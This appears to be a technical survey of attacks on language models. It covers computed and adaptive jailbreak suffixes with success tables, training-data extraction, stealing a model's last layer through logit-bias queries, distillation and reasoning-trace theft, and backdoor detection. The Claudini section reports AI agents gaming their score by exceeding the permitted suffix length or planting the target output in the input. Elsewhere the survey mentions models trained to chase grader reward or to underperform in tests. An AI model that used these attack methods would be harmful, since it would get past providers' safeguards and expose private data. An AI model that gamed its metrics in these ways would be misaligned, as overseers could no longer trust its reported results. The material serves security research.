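| Target model | Request alone | Request plus a hand-written demand for an agreeing opening | Best suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of several suffixes |
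|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column makes the attack look more effective because the attacker gets several tries at each request. The PaLM 2 test favoured the attacker even more. The model's replies varied from run to run, so the researchers looked at eight for each prompt and counted a success if any one complied. Even so, the suffixes clearly had an effect that the plain requests and the simple hand-written addition did not.

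The figure for GPT-3.5 is probably high largely because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and attacks on image models transfer better to a network's copies than to unrelated networks. Zou and colleagues raise this explanation and suggest testing it by building similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. More computation didn't always help. Success against the commercial models rose during the first half of a run and then began to fall, apparently because the suffix had become too specialised to the models it was optimised on.

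*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested computed suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently, despite the word "universal" in the 2023 paper's title. Much depended on how the developer had trained the model to refuse. Models trained on examples of good answers often refused ordinary harmful requests but complied when a computed suffix was added. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers resisted even suffixes computed directly on them.

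Transfer is weaker still when the attacker wants one exact output. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) used GCG on Vicuna-7B to compute inputs meant to force particular strings, then tried them unchanged on Vicuna-13B. None worked, although the two models belong to the same family.

### From weights to scores to text

Attackers of image models had run into the same limits and responded by querying the target model directly. Hayase and colleagues write that such attacks came close to 100% success with a few thousand queries per image on classifiers of everyday photographs, even when they aimed for a particular wrong label.

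They saw that GCG could be adapted in the same way, because only the first part of each step requires the weights. That part uses the gradient to make a shortlist. The second part chooses the best candidate using only L, which anyone can calculate from the token probabilities. So they made the shortlist with a small open model, which didn't have to be a good stand-in for the target, and tested the candidates on the commercial model. They then dropped the small model too. The gradient, they write, gives only a "rather weak signal", so a program can try random replacements and keep those that lower L. They halved the number of queries by testing one replacement at every position and then concentrating on the position where it lowered L most.

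Hayase and colleagues tested the version with the small open model on one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, with 574 harmful strings as targets. It made the model produce 79.6% of them for at most ten cents each and 86% for at most twenty. These rates overstate the attack's success, because 161 of the strings needed no search. A starting text that simply repeated the string was enough. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the state of the field, dismiss attacks that ask a model to repeat harmful text because they reveal no meaningful new weakness. Hayase and colleagues' result on OpenAI's content filter is more worrying, because they got past it nearly every time without a similar filter of their own to practise on.

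A provider can remove access to scores. Around September 2023 OpenAI stopped reporting probabilities for the tokens in a customer's own prompt, and in March 2024 it changed a setting that had let customers reconstruct them. According to Hayase and colleagues, customers could still infer the probabilities in May 2024, but at a much higher cost.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) wrote a prompt template by hand, sometimes adapting it to the target model, and then used random search to find a suffix that raised the probability of an agreeing first word. Anthropic's Claude models didn't expose probabilities, so for those they used either transfer or prefilling, a feature that let a customer write the first words of the model's reply. They reported 100% success on their test requests. Prefilling requires no calculation,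 and someone could think of it knowing only that a chatbot writes one token after another and that its opening words influence the rest.

Methods that use only the model's reply need even less access. In October 2023 Chao and colleagues published PAIR, in which one language model writes a request in ordinary prose, reads the target's answer and revises the request. According to the paper's title, this takes twenty queries. TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues, extends the idea to a branching tree of attempts. PAIR appeared four months before the work of Hayase and colleagues, so the access required did not fall steadily over time. Less access also meant less control over the output. Hayase and colleagues point out that methods of this kind get a model to comply in some way, but don't make it produce an exact string.

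### The designers' backgrounds

The people who did this work could all do machine-learning research, but their affiliations suggest a mixture of machine learning and academic security. Wagner was a professor of computer security at Berkeley, and he and Carlini published their image attacks at one of the main security conferences. The 2023 suffix attack came partly from Carnegie Mellon's CyLab, a security and privacy institute. Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote that paper, had worked on flaws in image classifiers in 2020 with colleagues at CyLab and the university's Software Engineering Institute. Hayase and colleagues worked at the University of Washington, ETH Zürich and Google DeepMind, and Andriushchenko and colleagues at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Affiliations are only limited evidence of how someone was trained.

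The same few researchers also recur across these papers. Carlini co-wrote the 2016 image attacks, the 2023 suffix attack, the query-based attack, the 2025 position paper and *The Attacker Moves Second*. Milad Nasr and Florian Tramèr each worked on three of these. So the papers aren't independent evidence about what background the work requires. They also come from people whose job is to publish, so a security consultant who wrote a random-search script for a client would not appear in this literature.

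The designers needed their machine-learning training for the gradient ranking, because someone has to know that the calculation exists, what it approximates and why it is too rough to use without checking. The score-based search is much closer to ordinary security work. It resembles fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program many random inputs and watches for problems. Nasr and colleagues name fuzzing as one of the few cases in which security people leave the search for an attack to an algorithm. A fuzzing specialist would still have had to think of measuring the probability of an agreeing opening, but people who wrote jailbreaks by hand already knew that the opening mattered. A capable security tester could probably have built the score-based attack with similar effort, though this can't be tested cleanly because the 2023 paper had already shown everyone where to look.

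### Unreliable on language models

In 2023 Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, suspected that automated attacks might make many existing safeguards insufficient because they were much faster and more effective than manual ones. Two years later Carlini and Nasr led *The Attacker Moves Second*, which calls gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommends methods that work on the text directly. Nasr and colleagues describe the existing automated attacks as slow, expensive, dependent on a lot of tuning and routinely worse than expert humans, though their own gradient attack succeeded in 96% of cases against one of the twelve defences they examined. They attribute the difficulty to the vast space of possible texts and the large, unpredictable effect that a small change of wording can have. The tight clustering that Mądry and colleagues saw with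 images, which made it hardly matter where a search began, has no known equivalent for text.

Rando and colleagues go a little further and call the search over text close to random search. They add that the goal is harder to write as a formula than "the label is wrong", because whether an answer is harmful is a judgement. The probability that the model's reply opens by agreeing is only a stand-in for that judgement. Many successful jailbreaks rely on a role, a long conversation or an appeal to sympathy, and nobody knows how to compute a gradient for these. Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote this paper, so it isn't an independent second opinion.

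Counting replies that contain no stock phrase of refusal can overstate an attack's success. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three open models and scored it in two ways. On a model with half a billion weights, 93.3% of harmful requests got a reply with no such phrase, but GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found only 62.6% of the replies harmful. A suffix can evidently stop a model from using these phrases without making it produce harmful content. Older success rates based on missing refusal phrases are therefore probably too high.

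Success, as judged by GPT-4o, fell to 39.9% on a model with about a billion weights and to 4.0% on one with 20 billion. Tan and colleagues attribute the fall to size, but their experiment can't establish this because the three models came from three developers, who trained them differently. Hayase and colleagues found that larger versions of Vicuna were harder to attack, but the smallest Llama 2 chat model resisted better than the largest Vicuna, so training seems to matter at least as much as size. Tan and colleagues also tried only 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, or 20,000 evaluations, less than a tenth of the number in the 2023 experiments. Their 4.0% result shows that an attack with few evaluations does badly on a newer model, but a longer attack might do better.

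### When an AI agent designs the algorithm

*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents, given the code of existing attacks and a way to score new ones, devised white-box attack algorithms that beat all 30 or more published methods in the comparison. If that holds up, someone with a model's weights and access to an agent may no longer need to know how to derive or improve such an algorithm. The process would still depend on expertise, however, because the agents relied heavily on what experts had already published.

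The researchers tested this by taking away the library and giving Claude Opus 4.6, the agent they used most, only GCG and an internet connection. The best loss it reached was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library (lower is better). Even then, it found another published method online to build on. When the researchers traced where the successful algorithms came from, they saw mostly recombination and tuning, with "fundamental algorithmic novelty" absent. Their guess, which may be right, is that their own set-up caused this by making the agents run every attack in full before learning anything from it, whereas a human researcher would look at half-finished attempts and develop a feel for the problem.

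The agents therefore seem to have made it easier to obtain one part of the expertise, the ability to implement thirty methods, combine them and patiently adjust their settings. The researchers still decided which quantity to minimise and which models to attack. They also kept back test cases that the agents never saw, and these proved essential. In one run, after the agent stopped finding real improvements, it began searching for lucky random starting points and exceeding the permitted suffix length. Its reported loss dropped sharply, but the attack did no better on the held-back cases.

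A different agent, GPT-5.5, put the desired output into the input at the start, which it could do because the input was longer than the output it had to force. This solved the task as the researchers had written it but was useless as a new algorithm, so they told the agent to stop. Someone who knew only that the score was improving might have been pleased with either result. The people who caught these shortcuts knew what an attack algorithm should achieve, and *Claudini* includes no trial in which someone without that knowledge supervised the agents.

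## Extracting training data and copying models through an interface

GCG and similar attacks start with a reply the attacker wants and search for an input that produces it. People who extract training data or copy a model instead collect replies, sometimes with the scores behind them, and infer something the provider keeps private, such as a passage of the training text or the weights in a layer. Collecting replies usually requires only an account. Working out what the replies reveal, and confirming that they reveal anything, is harder.

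### Membership inference

The simplest problem of this kind is to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) called this membership inference. Knowing that a record was included can itself reveal private information. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain illness, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training set also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

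Training reduces a model's error on the examples it sees, so the model tends to be more confident about those examples than about similar ones it has never seen. But some examples are easy even if the model has never seen them, so a probability of 0.97 means little without knowing what the model usually gives to unseen records of the same sort. Shokri and colleagues got that comparison by training "shadow models", imitations of the target, on data they had chosen themselves. Because they knew which records each shadow model had seen, they could train a classifier to distinguish the scores for seen and unseen records, then apply it to the target's scores. The method required access to the target's scores and a working knowledge of how training affects a model's outputs, but not access to the target's weights.

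### Ranking what GPT-2 wrote

With a language model, an attacker can let the model propose the records. GPT-2's weights were public, so anyone could have it write page after page, but most of the result was invention. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, ranked the pages by how likely the model found its own text. The usual measure is perplexity,

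exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

for a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ. It is low when the model assigned a high probability to each token in turn.

Low perplexity alone was a poor sign that GPT-2 had memorized a text, because repeated phrases and counting sequences are also easy to predict. "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" therefore compared GPT-2's likelihood with a reference, such as the likelihood from a smaller version of GPT-2 or the text's size after ordinary compression. Suppose the large and small models both give each token of a counting sequence an average probability of 0.9. For a stranger's address and telephone number, the large model gives 0.8 and the small one 0.02. Ranking by likelihood would put the counting sequence first, but the comparison picks out the address and telephone number, which the large model could hardly have predicted without having seen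 them.

The researchers took 1,800 candidates from the passages ranked highest by several versions of this test and searched for them on the web. OpenAI, which held the training data, helped confirm the matches, and 604 of the candidates turned out to be memorised. Some contained personal details. A user who came across one of these memorised passages would have had little reason to think it was real.

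How much a model memorises is still uncertain. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences and lists repetition in the training data as one factor that increases memorisation. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that larger models memorise more.

### A chatbot that stopped repeating itself

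The standard laboratory test for extraction gives a model 50 tokens of known training text and checks whether it produces the next 50. This works less well on chatbots, which tend to answer a passage instead of continuing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating and produced other text, some of it from its training data. About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages.

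Any user could see this kind of behaviour, as the Reddit user with the bulldog breeder's page did. Pasting a sentence into a search engine would sometimes have settled a single case, but the search engine might not list the page, and a match of a few words could be a coincidence.

Because Nasr and Carlini's team did not have OpenAI's training data, they combined several large public collections of web text, of the kind that developers train on, and searched them for exact matches with the model's output. They counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens matched. Suppose a fluent model writing something new would choose the same next token as some existing page half the time. It would match 10 tokens about once in 1,000 attempts, but 50 tokens only about once in 10¹⁵. Few people outside a research group could have supplied this proof, because it took terabytes of text, an index fast enough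 to search them, and an argument that the matches were not coincidence.

### False positives

That argument matters in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training text is public. They gave it the beginnings of Wikipedia entries from its training data and of comparable entries written too late to be in it. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens of the training entries 7.54% of the time. For the later entries, which it could not have memorised, the figure was 1.84%. So about a quarter of the apparent successes at that length were probably good guesses.

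They propose to make this comparison part of every claim. A researcher scores the suspected passage, for instance by the probability that the model generates it, then scores N comparable passages that the model has certainly not seen, and calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If one of 99 unseen passages scores as high as the suspect passage, p is 2/100. A researcher who concludes that the model trained on a passage whenever p is at most 0.02 will be wrong for at most 2% of unseen passages. This limit holds only if the comparison passages are unseen and are comparable to the suspect passage, and both are hard to establish for a commercial model with secret training data. A passage that fails the test may still be stored in the model's weights.

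The same comparison helps avoid a mistake that is easy to make with computed attacks. One earlier procedure searched for an input that would force a model to produce a given sentence, and counted the sentence as memorised if the input was shorter than the sentence. By this test, Llama 2 13B had memorised a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues repeated that result, then succeeded just as well with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. A strong enough search can apparently force a model to produce a sentence it has never seen, so success alone is not evidence of memorisation.

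Someone with the weights can detect much fainter traces of memorised text than a customer can. Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token book passage could count as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, because passages in comparable unseen text stayed below that. No customer would ever see such a passage through repeated queries. Cooper and colleagues therefore call memorised text "extractable" only if a realistic number of queries would almost certainly produce it.

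### Whole books from commercial models

Books are easier to check than web pages because the tester knows what the output should be. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen books on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more if the continuation roughly matched the book. They had no access to scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked.

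The figures below are for one run per model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Altered instructions before the model complied | Share of the book recovered almost word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

If each altered instruction had one chance in a thousand of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be about 23% with 258 instructions and more than 99% with 5,179.

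The share of the book recovered is m / |B|, where |B| is the number of words in the book and m counts only words in long matching passages. The program joins matching stretches separated by a few differing words, then discards any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. If a model reproduced passages of 900, 150 and 60 words from a book of 100,000 words, m would be 1,050 and the share 1.05%. The 100-word minimum excludes some real extraction but reduces the risk of counting coincidental matches.

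These are the team's best results, and the settings differed between models, so the results can't be used to rank the four companies. Most of the experiments on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two books in copyright and two in the public domain. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about the procedure in September 2025 and found in December that it still worked on some of the systems.

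This procedure required much less knowledge of models than the work on GPT-2. A publisher's lawyer with a copy of the novel could have tried the requests that worked on Gemini and Grok and compared the results by eye. The researchers' expertise helped them choose targets, mostly books that earlier work had shown Llama 3.1 70B to have heavily memorised, and defend the claim that a match proved something. Some extraction still requires more elaborate tools. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes work from 2025 that recovered the data developers use in the later stages of training. That work compared passages by their embeddings, which can reveal leaks of meaning even when the wording differs.

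### Solving for the weights

Extracting training text from a model recovers what it learned from. Model stealing aims at the model itself. The classic example is a small predictor that returns a probability, which Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. For logistic regression, a standard method of classification, the probability is

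p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

where x is the list of input numbers, w the list of weights and b a constant. Rearranging gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

so each query supplies one linear equation in the unknown weights. With d inputs there are d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 well-chosen queries settle them. If there are two inputs, asking about (0, 0) gives b, asking about (1, 0) gives b + w₁, and asking about (0, 1) gives b + w₂. The attacker now has the whole model after three questions.

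Proofpoint's attackers, by contrast, trained a copy that behaved roughly like the original. Researchers have made exact copies of small neural networks of a simple type by exploiting the structure of each kind of model. Those methods did not carry over to commercial language models, according to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They rely on tiny changes to the input, which are impractical with tokens, and language models are also far larger and contain components that the methods can't handle. Carlini and colleagues instead started from the output end and extracted only the last layer.

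### Five tokens and a hidden size of two

A language model finishes its calculation with a list of numbers called the hidden vector, which is much shorter than the vocabulary. The last layer turns it into one logit per token by multiplying it by a fixed matrix:

z = W g

Here g is the hidden vector, with h entries, and z is the list of logits, with one entry for each of the l tokens. W has l rows and h columns. In Meta's LLaMA models, l is 32,000 and h is between 4,096 and 8,192. Changing the prompt changes g but not W.

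Take a model with five tokens and a hidden size of two, and let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 3). Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 5). The attacker sees neither W nor these vectors, only the logits:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 3 | −1 | −5 |
| E | 1 | 8 | 15 |

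The attacker can check whether the third column equals a times the first plus b times the second. Token A gives 2a + b = 0 and token B gives a + 3b = 5, so a = −1 and b = 2. With those values, the formula gives 5, −5 and 15 for the remaining tokens, which match the logits in the third column. Five unrelated numbers would almost never fit this way. Any further prompt would also produce a mixture of the same two columns, because every hidden vector has only two entries.

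The number of columns that are not mixtures of the others is called the rank of the matrix. If Q is the matrix of all the logits collected and G the matrix of the hidden vectors behind them, then

Q = W G, so rank(Q) ≤ h

and the two are equal when the prompts are varied enough and W has no redundant columns. The attacker keeps sending prompts until the rank stops growing, and the value at which it stops is the hidden size.

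Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is a perfect mixture. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the singular values of Q, which measure how much the columns vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where they suddenly drop almost to zero. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the method gave 2,047. On the smallest GPT-2, it gave 757, and the researchers found that the model does use only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

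The same data also give the last layer, up to a change of coordinates. In the toy case, the columns for the first two prompts form a five-by-two matrix that can replace W if the hidden vectors are rewritten to match. Querying the model's outputs cannot distinguish W from such a replacement. The last layer is a small part of a model. In a LLaMA model with seven billion weights, it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the total.

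### From the toy case to OpenAI

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned every logit. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bonus to chosen logits. Adding a large bonus B to token i brings it into the visible five, next to the token R that was already the likeliest. Both log-probabilities, written y, contain the same correction for the rest of the vocabulary, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

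zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

If the bonus B is 10 and the visible difference is 8, token i's logit was originally 2 below R's. Each query yields four new logits this way. Hiding the probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not fully prevent it, since a customer can still adjust the bonuses until a different token becomes the most likely.

OpenAI gave permission for the tests, and confirmed that each hidden size was right.

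| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They withheld the last two sizes at OpenAI's request and did not attempt to extract the layers marked as estimates. However, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published nearly the same method at about the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, at a cost of under $1,000. They described the leak more as a feature than a flaw, because customers can use the pattern in the logits as a signature to check whether a provider has quietly changed its model.

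Two teams had the idea independently, which suggests that many people who knew how language models are built could have had it. Both teams had that knowledge, so their success is little evidence about people without it. The mathematics is first-year linear algebra, which many security testers have studied. But they probably wouldn't have known that a model produces its logits by multiplying a shorter vector by a fixed matrix, and without knowing that, a tester has no reason to compute the rank of the outputs. Carlini and Tramèr had also worked on both the GPT-2 and ChatGPT extractions, so the field has relied on a small group here too.

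Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces, which made the attack more expensive or impossible. OpenAI's change was probably the March 2024 one that also made score-based jailbreaks more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several such repairs, including letting a customer use the bonus or see the probabilities but not both in one query, and adding false dimensions to the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is. The repairs take some functions away from honest customers. Even a few scores may reveal more than providers expect. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the 20 highest logits were enough to predict, better than chance, features of an input that the question was not about.

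### Leaked weight files

Someone who obtains the weights file has every layer of the model without solving any equations. In early March 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA models for download on the message board 4chan, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral also leaked online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required any understanding of what the files contained, because the people responsible already had access to them and passed them on.

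A leaked file also puts the model beyond its developer's control. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said that when developers publish a model's weights on purpose, its safeguards are "effectively meaningless" because users can remove them. The same must be true of safeguards on a leaked model.

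### Copying by asking

A competitor can also copy what a model does without learning any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. It collects prompts x and the stronger model's replies y, and adjusts its own model g to make

−Σ log g(y | x)

as small as possible. This is ordinary language-model training with someone else's answers as the text, and developers often do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. The attacker needs an ML-trained team to design useful prompts and to train the copy, but there is no hidden flaw to discover. Every customer receives the replies.

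Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude in breach of its terms, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Proxy services resold access to Claude and spread the traffic over many accounts, more than 20,000 in one network. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, shared payment methods, request data that matched profiles of their staff, and in some cases reports from other firms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

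OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of similar copying in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* noted that Anthropic had explained its accusations in detail, unlike OpenAI and other American companies that had made similar ones.

The most valuable outputs for copying a model are its reasoning traces, the long reasoning that newer models write out before they answer. Providers hide them partly for this reason. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers.

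The design of the interface also exposed reasoning traces. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI return the hidden reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request so that the provider doesn't have to store it. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that a weaker model from the same provider would often accept a trace that a stronger one had written. They then got the weaker model, which had fewer safeguards, to write the trace out. The finding came from asking who can replay an encrypted message and to whom, an everyday question for a security tester, and did not depend on gradients or likelihoods.

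Providers charge for hidden reasoning by the token. The researchers had no originals to check the recovered text against, so they compared the length of each recovered trace with the provider's token count, over 120 programming problems. The two mostly agreed closely. This makes it unlikely that the text was invented wholesale, though Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show every word is right.

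The flaw also exposed private data from people outside the rivalry between companies. Developers had published logs of their sessions without knowing what the encrypted blocks in them contained. The researchers decoded 315,320 of these blocks and recovered 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and 367 pieces of personal information.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that new safeguards had reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and named another Chinese developer, Z.ai, which did not immediately respond. Some of the changes address the kind of weakness that Panfilov and colleagues had found. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99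 % les attaques* reports that older Claude models can no longer read traces from the newest ones, and that Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepts a trace only from the organisation whose request produced it. The article also notes that Anthropic measured the percentages itself, without an independent audit, and that distillers may have moved to other providers.

### Documented losses

The logit-rank attack seems to have caused almost no loss beyond the functions that providers withdrew. The researchers had OpenAI's approval, deleted what they had taken, and saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing one layer. The clearest loss so far from extracting training data is legal. In a case brought by the music-rights society GEMA, which involved simple requests to the model, a German court ruled against OpenAI. It held that both memorised text in a model and its reproduction in replies can infringe copyright.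 The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues described it, and they contrast it with two American cases in which judges noted the lack of compelling evidence of such copying.

The published logs did expose credentials, but Panfilov and colleagues found them through research, which doesn't show that anyone misused them. The harm from the LLaMA leak is also hard to estimate, because Meta itself offered a successor for general download a few months later.

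Going by the published numbers, mass querying has done the most damage. It is the only one of these methods that a developer has described competitors using on a large, sustained scale, and defending against it has been expensive. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic said it turned away revenue from trillions of paid tokens. But nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which says it was harmed and also used the accusation to argue for tighter export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic wrote that the rivals' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gave no measurement of how much any model had improved. The claim seems especially hard to judge for DeepSeek, which accounted for fewer than 1% of the exchanges.

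The comparison is also biased toward losses that leave records. A provider can count suspicious accounts and the tokens they bought. It is much less likely to notice someone who spends a few hundred dollars on queries to recover strangers' personal details, and those strangers have no logs to check.

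## Finding backdoors and hidden behaviours

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger. On every other input the model can behave exactly as its owner expects, so a tester searching for a backdoor gets almost no feedback. Someone who computes an adversarial suffix or extracts training text gets more, such as a falling loss or a passage that turns up on the web.

Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are

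50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

such sequences. A tester who sent 1,000 queries a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all, and a fourth token would raise that to about 200 million years. If the trigger works anywhere in a text, the tester could pack many sequences into each long input, but the model would still have to read about 125 trillion tokens. The tester would also have to recognise the planted behaviour, which might be no more conspicuous than a small mistake in a piece of code.

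Real triggers may be easier to find than this. An attacker who wants a backdoor to go off in ordinary use needs a trigger that occurs there, such as a company's name, which a tester might guess. The model may also react slightly to two of the three tokens, so a tester who sees scores could build up the trigger one token at a time. But a tester can't know in advance whether either is true.

### A sticker on a stop sign

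Research on backdoors in neural networks goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Training a network is expensive, so companies often pay a cloud provider to do it, or download a trained network and adapt it. A dishonest supplier could provide a network that does its job but also has hidden behaviour. The researchers built a classifier of American street signs that lost less than 1% in accuracy compared with one without a backdoor. When a stop sign carried a small mark, such as a yellow Post-it note, the classifier identified it as a speed limit sign.

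A customer would normally test such a network on images kept back from training. None of those images has the sticker, so the network passes. Even after the researchers retrained the network on Swedish signs, it did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

The idea did not require studying a model's weights. It applies an old security question, what a supplier might hide in a product, to a new kind of product. Carrying it out required being able to train a network, but no new mathematics.

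An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without access to the model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that in 2025 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text let users get past the model's safeguards. They call this a successful backdoor, but they cite an account that Pliny co-wrote, which is weaker evidence than an independent test. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. If the number needed stays the same as models and their training data grow, the planted text becomes a smaller share of what a developer would have to check.

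### Searching the weights for a trigger

Someone who holds the weights can let the network help with the search. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each label t it looks for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to every image:

minimise over m and p: Σₓ loss_t((1 − m)·x + m·p) + λ·|m|

Here m marks the pixels the patch covers, p gives their colours, |m| is the patch's size, and λ sets the weight on keeping the patch small. The search follows the gradient of this sum.

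If a network has no backdoor, making it classify every image as a given digit takes a large patch. Suppose a search for the smallest such patch needs about 80 pixels for most digits but only 9 for the digit 4. The network probably has a backdoor that leads to 4, and the 9 pixels are probably close to the trigger. The tester has found them without guessing the trigger or seeing a triggered image.

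The calculation is nearly the same as the one that produces an adversarial image, so people who knew those attacks were well placed to think of it. It relies on a small, fixed trigger, few enough labels to check each one, and a network that responds a little to part of the trigger. If the network reacted only to the complete trigger, the gradient would give no direction to follow. The search is harder in language models because they have no short list of possible outputs and their inputs are discrete tokens.

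Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a backdoor can also respond to a sentence pattern or a style of writing, not just a fixed string. Blocking one example then achieves little, because the attacker can write another. The defender has to find the rule that determines which inputs trigger the backdoor.

### The argument for access to internals

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only query a system can't try every input, so they have to guess which inputs matter. They cite evidence that such guesses are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, including backdoors. They add that auditors with the weights could also use gradients, read activations and train the model further to bring out dormant abilities. They treat access to training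 data, code and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access.

When the paper was written, outside auditors of the leading commercial systems had mostly had only query access, as far as was publicly known. The paper shows that such auditors have fewer tools, but it doesn't measure how often the tools that need more access find something that queries miss.

An auditing game tests whether people can find a behaviour that another group has planted in a model, without being told what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded it during training, even through behaviour nobody wanted. Three of the four teams worked out the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth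 could only query the model through an interface.

That result fits the argument, but it comes from four teams and one model. The successful teams also had both the model's weights and its training data, and searching the data for odd documents doesn't require gradients. In a different game, with models that deliberately underperform in tests, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that query access was not enough to identify them.

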